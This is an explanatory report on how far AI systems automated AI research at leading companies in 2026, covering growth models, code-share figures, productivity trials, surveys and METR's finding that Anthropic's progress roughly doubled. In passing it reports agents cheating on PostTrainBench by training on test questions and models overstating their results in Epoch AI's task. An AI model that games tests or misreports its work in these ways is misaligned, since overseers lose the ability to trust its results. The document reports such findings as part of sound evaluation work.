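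The growth rate of A is δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a tenfold increase in L immediately makes the growth rate about four times as high, because 10^0.6 ≈ 4. But A then rises faster than in the baseline, so A^(−0.5) falls faster too. Once A is 16 times its baseline level, A^(−0.5) is a quarter of its baseline value, which cancels the increase in the growth rate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Eventually |
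|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency without AI | 3x | 3x | 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Yearly growth in efficiency with AI | 15x | 5.2x | 3.9x | 3.4x | 3x |
| Efficiency relative to the baseline at year's end | 5x | 9x | 12x | 13x | 16x |

At 3x a year, a factor of 16 is about two and a half years of progress. The company gains this lead once and keeps it, with more than half of the gain coming in the first year.

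A tenfold increase in speed would have a larger effect than a tenfold increase in staff, because faster researchers don't get in one another's way as extra researchers do. The growth rate would initially rise tenfold, and efficiency would end up 100 times higher than it otherwise would have been, a lead of about four years. Efficiency would still return to tripling every year. Benjamin Jones reaches the same conclusion for any field in which progress is exponential and gets harder as it goes on.

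A lasting increase in the growth rate therefore requires an uplift that keeps growing. In the example, doubling the growth rate of efficiency at first takes an uplift equivalent to having 3.2 times the staff. To keep the growth rate doubled, the uplift has to grow 2.5-fold every year, reaching the equivalent of about 50 times the staff after three years.

The requirement is tougher when experiment compute matters too, because AI then has to compensate for chips arriving no faster than before. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weights and both triple every year on the baseline. Making algorithms improve twice as fast takes a fourfold labour uplift at the start, but that uplift must then grow ninefold a year, passing 10x after five months. Cotra makes a similar adjustment for Anthropic, raising the estimate of the uplift it now needs from 4–9x to perhaps 10x because progress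 there had already been fast for several months. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. On this reckoning, if Anthropic's models stopped becoming more useful to its researchers, capability growth would drift back towards its old rate even if everyone there kept working ten times as fast.

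## How much AI research do AI systems now do?

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading AI companies and do much of the work of running experiments, while people still make most decisions about what to try. By Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up research overall.

To improve a model, researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it, fix whatever breaks, and interpret the results. They then decide whether to include the change in the next large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, points out that a failure at any stage can hold up the rest. The table shows roughly how researchers and AI systems divide this work as of mid-2026.

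| Stage | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | People, sometimes with suggestions from AI |
| Designing experiments | People set the goal, and AI increasingly works out the method |
| Writing code | AI |
| Running and debugging | AI, with people stepping in on longer problems |
| Interpreting results | AI finds patterns and draws charts, and people decide what to believe |
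| Deciding what enters the final model | People |

### Writing code and running experiments

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. At Google, AI generated half of all new code by early 2026, according to a company figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026).

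These percentages measure who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do, how good it is or whether anyone needed it. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, adds that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that often nobody fully understands how it fits into the larger system. It says this does less damage in research than one might expect, because most experiments run in small, fairly self-contained projects where an occasional fault isn't a catastrophe. Anthropic is more positive about quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though they did not all agree.

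AI systems have also become good at running experiments that somebody else designed. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

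The test shows that Claude can now outperform people at a well-defined optimisation problem. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude does not have to decide whether the code is worth speeding up. Anthropic also could not train its largest models 52 times as fast, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs.

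Debugging is less well defined, because nobody knows at the start what the answer will look like. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The problem would normally take two to three days. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. The rate also depends on which tasks staff choose to delegate.

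OpenAI has indirect evidence of the same shift. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Agents also still need a lot of human guidance. When OpenAI examined successful agent tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, it found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of them. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition and still need someone to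 correct it several times a day.

### How much of the whole process?

Measures of coding miss most other stages of AI research, so companies have begun to publish broader figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. By August 2026, Claude was completing 26% of the work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

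*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The scale, devised by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

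The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how fast the work changed, because the index counts the share of work above a threshold. If half of all tasks were just below AL4, a slightly better model could move them all above the threshold within a month, and the index would rise by 50 points although people's working days had changed only a little. The index can also understate Claude's role, since the 74% of work that Claude did not lead includes a great deal that it did jointly with people. Claude rated its own contribution, with no outside check on the ratings.

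Another way to measure AI's share is to compare its working hours with people's. OpenAI found that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 6 to 1 for August. Anthropic's figure covers interactive agents across the whole company, including sales and legal work, while OpenAI's covers only research, so Anthropic isn't necessarily twice as automated as OpenAI.

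Running time is a poor measure of work done because it counts eight hours spent on a dead end as a full day, and a day's work finished in ten minutes as only ten minutes. Use is also very uneven. The median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

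OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But they had much more computing power than before, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that no single number can measure how automated AI research is, and propose that companies track several things together, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how research spending is split between people and computing power. If AI made more of a company's important decisions but reviewers also found more defects in the AI's work, the company would have automated a lot, but not well. Time records would be especially useful because they would show what people do with the hours that AI frees. At Anthropic, some of that time goes into keeping up with the agents. Wilmers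 and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff have started building tools to summarise and monitor it.

Outsiders have had only limited means of checking any of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, noted that models had reached the top scores on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them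 was low. METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic has said that it will embed outside evaluators who can monitor its published measurements.

### Research from start to finish

A more direct test is to give AI agents an entire research problem and compare their results with those of human researchers. The clearest success so far is Anthropic's *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

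The researchers scored each method by how much of a performance gap it recovered. The gap was the difference between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

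The agents designed every experiment themselves, but the comparison was uneven. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. The agents' time was cheap, though, at about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring method. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, which is how promising ideas from small experiments usually fail.

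*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a developer's ordinary work. An agent gets a small model that can only predict text, one high-end chip and ten hours to train the model to do as well as possible on a particular benchmark. Models trained by the best agent scored 23% on average, compared with 51% for the versions the original developers released. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. One trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%, though Google needed a model that was good at many things and the agent could concentrate on one. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

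Inventing a new method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

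*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided this problem by using two research questions whose answers nobody had published. Agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. With only two questions, the study can't establish how often agents fail, but it shows that agents can complete every practical step of a project and still not produce research that experts accept.

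Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops often accept preliminary work, so passing review there is a much weaker test than satisfying people who have studied the same question for months.

### Judging what is worth trying

AI systems do best in these tests when they can check their results quickly. An agent trying to speed up code learns within minutes whether a change worked, so it can succeed by trying hundreds of changes, even if none of them is a very good idea. Quick checks also help during training. In mathematics and coding, developers have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on whether each attempt succeeded. This training is harder to apply to choosing research projects, because a choice may take months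 to prove right or wrong and researchers rarely try the alternatives.

Epoch AI's task also had a measurable goal, so quick checking isn't the whole explanation. Another likely difference is the amount of resources each attempt takes. When an experiment takes a lot of resources, an agent can't search by trial and error for long and has to choose well among many possible methods.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, and found 129 points when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to each of these points and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5,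 the company's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

The test includes only moments when Anthropic's researchers chose badly, so Claude could do better in half of them and still have much worse judgement overall. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The test also concerns only the next step in an investigation already under way, which is a much smaller decision than what to investigate.

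Evidence on larger decisions is scarce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect the generation and selection of ideas. Wen and colleagues (2025) did test selection, by asking AI systems to predict which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. The systems beat human experts in some cases, though choosing between two existing ideas is easier than finding a good one.

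At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that researchers' agents produced in August 2026, although every category of use had grown since January. The small share is weak evidence that people still make the decisions. Planning would account for little of the agents' output even if they made many of the decisions, because it takes one sentence to cancel a project and thousands of lines to program one. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

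Anthropic argues that poor judgement may not hold AI back much. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because they found that two changes, one of them the transformer, brought most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency they traced. But they left out progress in data and post-training, which may depend more on many small improvements. If it does, AI could contribute a great deal before it learns to choose its own research questions.

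## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

Estimates of AI's effect on technical work range from a slight slowdown to a thirteenfold speed-up. Some of this range reflects better models, since the slowdown dates from early 2025 and models have improved since then, but much of the rest comes from how people measured the effect. Trials tend to leave out the work that AI speeds up most, while code counts and staff surveys tend to include work that hardly matters.

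### Trials with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done with AI should have been no easier on average than the others.

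METR (2026) recounts that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet just after doing the work, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points. METR and Anthropic both now cite this result as a reason to discount self-reported productivity.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because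 they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and a tenth that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low. It also found that recorded times were less reliable than before, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

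*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tested how much this selection could matter. A reanalysis with assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. But reweighting cannot account for kinds of tasks that nobody submitted.

Records of everyday work include the tasks that the trials left out. Amy Deng of METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and Deng compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent. These ratios are upper bounds on the overall gain, because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to AI, including jobs they might otherwise have skipped.

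### Eight times as much code

Merged code per person at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out how large the true gain could be, in the note whose Cobb-Douglas estimate of 2.8x appeared earlier. The full argument uses a more general model, in which a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work so as to get the most value from it. If coding used to take a share p of that time and AI makes it s times as fast, the labour uplift u is:

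u = [p · s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

The parameter σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. At σ = 0, extra code can't make up for it at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

Nobody knows σ for AI research, and the answer normally depends on it heavily. In the earlier example of coding becoming ten times as fast, the uplift of 1.8x corresponds to σ = 0 and 3.2x to σ = 1, while σ = 2 would give 5.5x. Kwa avoids most of this uncertainty by starting from the amount of code produced instead of the speed of coding. In the same model, code output rises by a factor M = s^σ / u^(σ−1). Setting M to 8 and p to one half gives:

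| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speed-up in coding, but the extra code is worth little. When σ is high, a modest speed-up is enough, and the extra code is worth more. Near σ = 1, the net effect of changing σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the multiple of code produced. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. The note's title, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, refers to this.

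Because of this coincidence, the estimate depends little on σ, but it depends much more on Kwa's assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of 30% would reduce the uplift to 1.9x, and a share of 70% would raise it to 4.3x.

The estimate would also be lower if AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

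AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to 2.3–2.7x, and allowing for wordier code as well lowers it to 1.8–2.1x. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6x in the Cobb-Douglas version.

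Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. Any help from AI with other work would raise that figure. For example, if AI also made the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times as fast, the unadjusted estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

### From code to finished software

Outside the AI companies, large increases in code have led to much smaller increases in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

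| What each developer produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3x |

Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, slightly more than the increase at Anthropic, but increased releases by only 20%. More new apps appeared in several app stores, but customers' total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

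Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and preparing releases, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value that low doesn't fit easily into Kwa's model, because an eightfold rise in code would then require coding to be about 270 times as fast and researchers to spend less than 2% of their time on it. Kwa rules out values below 0.5 for this reason.

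Both elasticities could be right, because they measure somewhat different things. Kwa's describes how one researcher divides the day, while the elasticity in Demirer and colleagues' study describes how AI output combines with human effort at successive stages of production. But if 0.25 did apply to AI research, much of Anthropic's extra code would have to be nearly worthless, and the uplift from faster coding alone could never exceed 2.5x, however good the tools became.

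Releases may also be a poor guide to research. A release can contain more than it used to, and researchers often need code only to produce one experimental result, not a product. The gap between lines of code and useful results is therefore probably smaller in a research laboratory than on GitHub.

A company that set out to double its output provides evidence closer to an AI developer's situation. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm reached the target in the tenth month.

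The added pull requests were larger than before and more often contained new features or bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Working longer accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the firm, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and then kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

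The firm reversed no larger a share of changes than before, so quality did not visibly suffer. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The gain was also concentrated in newer code, with almost none in old code. Anthropic likewise reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

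### What researchers report

Surveys ask people to estimate AI's whole effect on their work, including work that produces no code. In the earliest, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI Futures Project asked a handful of researchers from leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up progress in algorithms. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, and *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey of 132 people. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders more detailed questions.

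| Date | Who answered | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Researchers at leading AI companies | 1.1–1.2x for the company's algorithmic progress |
| 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | 1.5x, up from 1.2x a year earlier |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic staff using Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x, with answers from 1.3x to 8x |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4–2x in value, 3x in speed |
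| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | 4x with Mythos Preview |

The rise from 1.1x to 4x exaggerates the change, because the first row is about a company's algorithmic progress and the last is about individual output. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, algorithmic progress of 1.1–1.2x corresponds to a labour uplift of 1.2–1.4x. The same distinction may explain why Dario Amodei estimated only a 15–20% speed-up from coding models in February 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting 2x. He was describing "total factor" productivity, which covers more than labour. Reported gains have still clearly grown. METR's respondents put their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026.

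Anthropic found its staff's estimate of a 4x uplift plausible but expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower". Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed about 1.55x for Anthropic overall and 1.75x for research engineering, with low confidence in both. Greenblatt also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

### Why people overstate the gain

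When people estimate how much AI speeds them up, they often count work they would never have done without it. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher might report being almost four times as fast. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the website and spent the time on something else, and if that would have been equally useful, AI has added nothing.

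The effect can be much larger in practice. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's code, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but it had long put off this work and would be unlikely to have assigned someone to it for four years. In the company's 2025 survey, staff said 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

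METR therefore asked its respondents separately about value, for example how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. They estimated much smaller gains in value than in speed, and even these estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

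Anthropic's March poll asked about projects that staff would have pursued anyway, to try to exclude work they would have skipped without AI. But staff could still confuse the speed of a task with the speed of a project. Someone who finishes the coding in a quarter of the time may answer "4x", even though meetings, planning and waiting for results take as long as before. If coding used to take half of that person's time, then by Amdahl's law, coding four times faster makes their work as a whole only 1.6x faster. Greenblatt's 1.55x and the staff's 4x could therefore be consistent, if the 4x describes coding alone and the 1.55x describes all of their work.

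Surveys can also make AI look weaker than it is. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

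The wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff that their responses would help it decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and introduced the key question as one about abilities it did not expect to see. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no evidence that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind.

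METR objected more broadly that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, as its 2025 trial had shown, and especially bad at judging the limits of a model they have barely used. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Even a perfect survey on this question would have been weak evidence about labour uplift, because AI could greatly speed up a company's researchers without being able to replace any of them.

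### The range for 2026

The evidence fits a labour uplift of about 1.5–3x at leading AI companies in the first half of 2026. Greenblatt's guess and Kwa's estimate with Rush's discounts are near the bottom of this range, as is the gain that He and colleagues measured at an ordinary software company. Kwa's less heavily discounted estimates are near the top. The uplift would be 4x only if Anthropic's staff had judged their own productivity almost perfectly, which the company doubts. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, an uplift of 1.5–3x would make algorithms improve about 1.2–1.7 times as fast.

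The uplift was probably higher by the end of the year. Code output per person at Anthropic more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and the models kept improving. The size of the increase in uplift is hard to establish, even with access to the company's internal data. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

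## Has capability growth already become steeper?

Capability growth has probably become steeper at Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it. The evidence for other developers is weaker and more mixed.

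### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw detailed measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it neither requested nor received access to them.

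METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most but not all of the team judged this to be so, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain.

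The main evidence that METR could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect Anthropic's data with Epoch AI's, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly. The table shows how much faster scores have risen since October 2025 than in the earlier period.

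| METR's analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2x |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

### How to measure a bend

To estimate a change of slope, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, chooses a break point, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. If scores rise by b₁ points a year before the break and b₂ points a year after it, the speed-up is b₂/b₁. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) gives the recent slope in METR's chart as 29 points a year. With a speed-up of 1.9x, the earlier slope would have been about 15 points a year.

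The estimated speed-up depends on the earlier slope as much as the recent one. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, so the baseline may be lower than the company's normal pace. If its normal pace was 20 points a year, the same recent growth would be a 1.45x speed-up. Choosing the break point after looking at the scores can exaggerate the speed-up further, because it is tempting to place it between a few disappointing models and a few good ones that followed.

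There are also few models on either side of the break. Anthropic fitted a trend line to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, of which there were only eight. METR's 95% interval of 1.5–2.8x accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models, so the full uncertainty is wider.

Unreleased models help fill in the recent part of the chart, because otherwise outsiders would see progress only after Anthropic chose to release it. Since these models have no release date, METR could use the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. But an analyst has to date old and new models the same way. If old models got their release dates and new ones got earlier, internal dates, the recent gains would seem to have taken less time than they did.

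The index's units may also be uneven. A benchmark shows which tasks a model gets right, and an analyst has to make assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks to turn those results into points. If a benchmark contains 50 tasks of almost the same difficulty, a slightly better model might solve most of them, and its score would jump unless the index allowed for the clustering. According to Brinsa, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x under different assumptions about difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

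The lower figure with all developers included is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later gains look too large. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4x may be too low. Anthropic's newest models also get nearly everything right on many of the index's benchmarks, so those benchmarks are of little use for measuring how much better one model is than another.

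METR based its judgement that progress had roughly doubled on both the AECI and internal evidence that it could not publish, so the weaknesses of the AECI do not show that the judgement is wrong.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the disagreement about the trend concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 5.8 AECI points above the line through the company's earlier leading models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

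If AI had already made all of Anthropic's research much faster, we would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still believed AI assistance had not caused the jump in capabilities (*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report).

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offered other explanations. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the public ECI. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that makes its model much larger all at once gets a capability gain early but can't repeat the step at the same rate.

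Some outside tests showed a smaller jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in at least one of ten attempts. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already come very close. A test that counts only complete successes can make a small improvement look like a new ability.

In June, METR (2026) ran the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve, but METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This does not contradict its November assessment, because the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities and an on-trend advance can still be fast.

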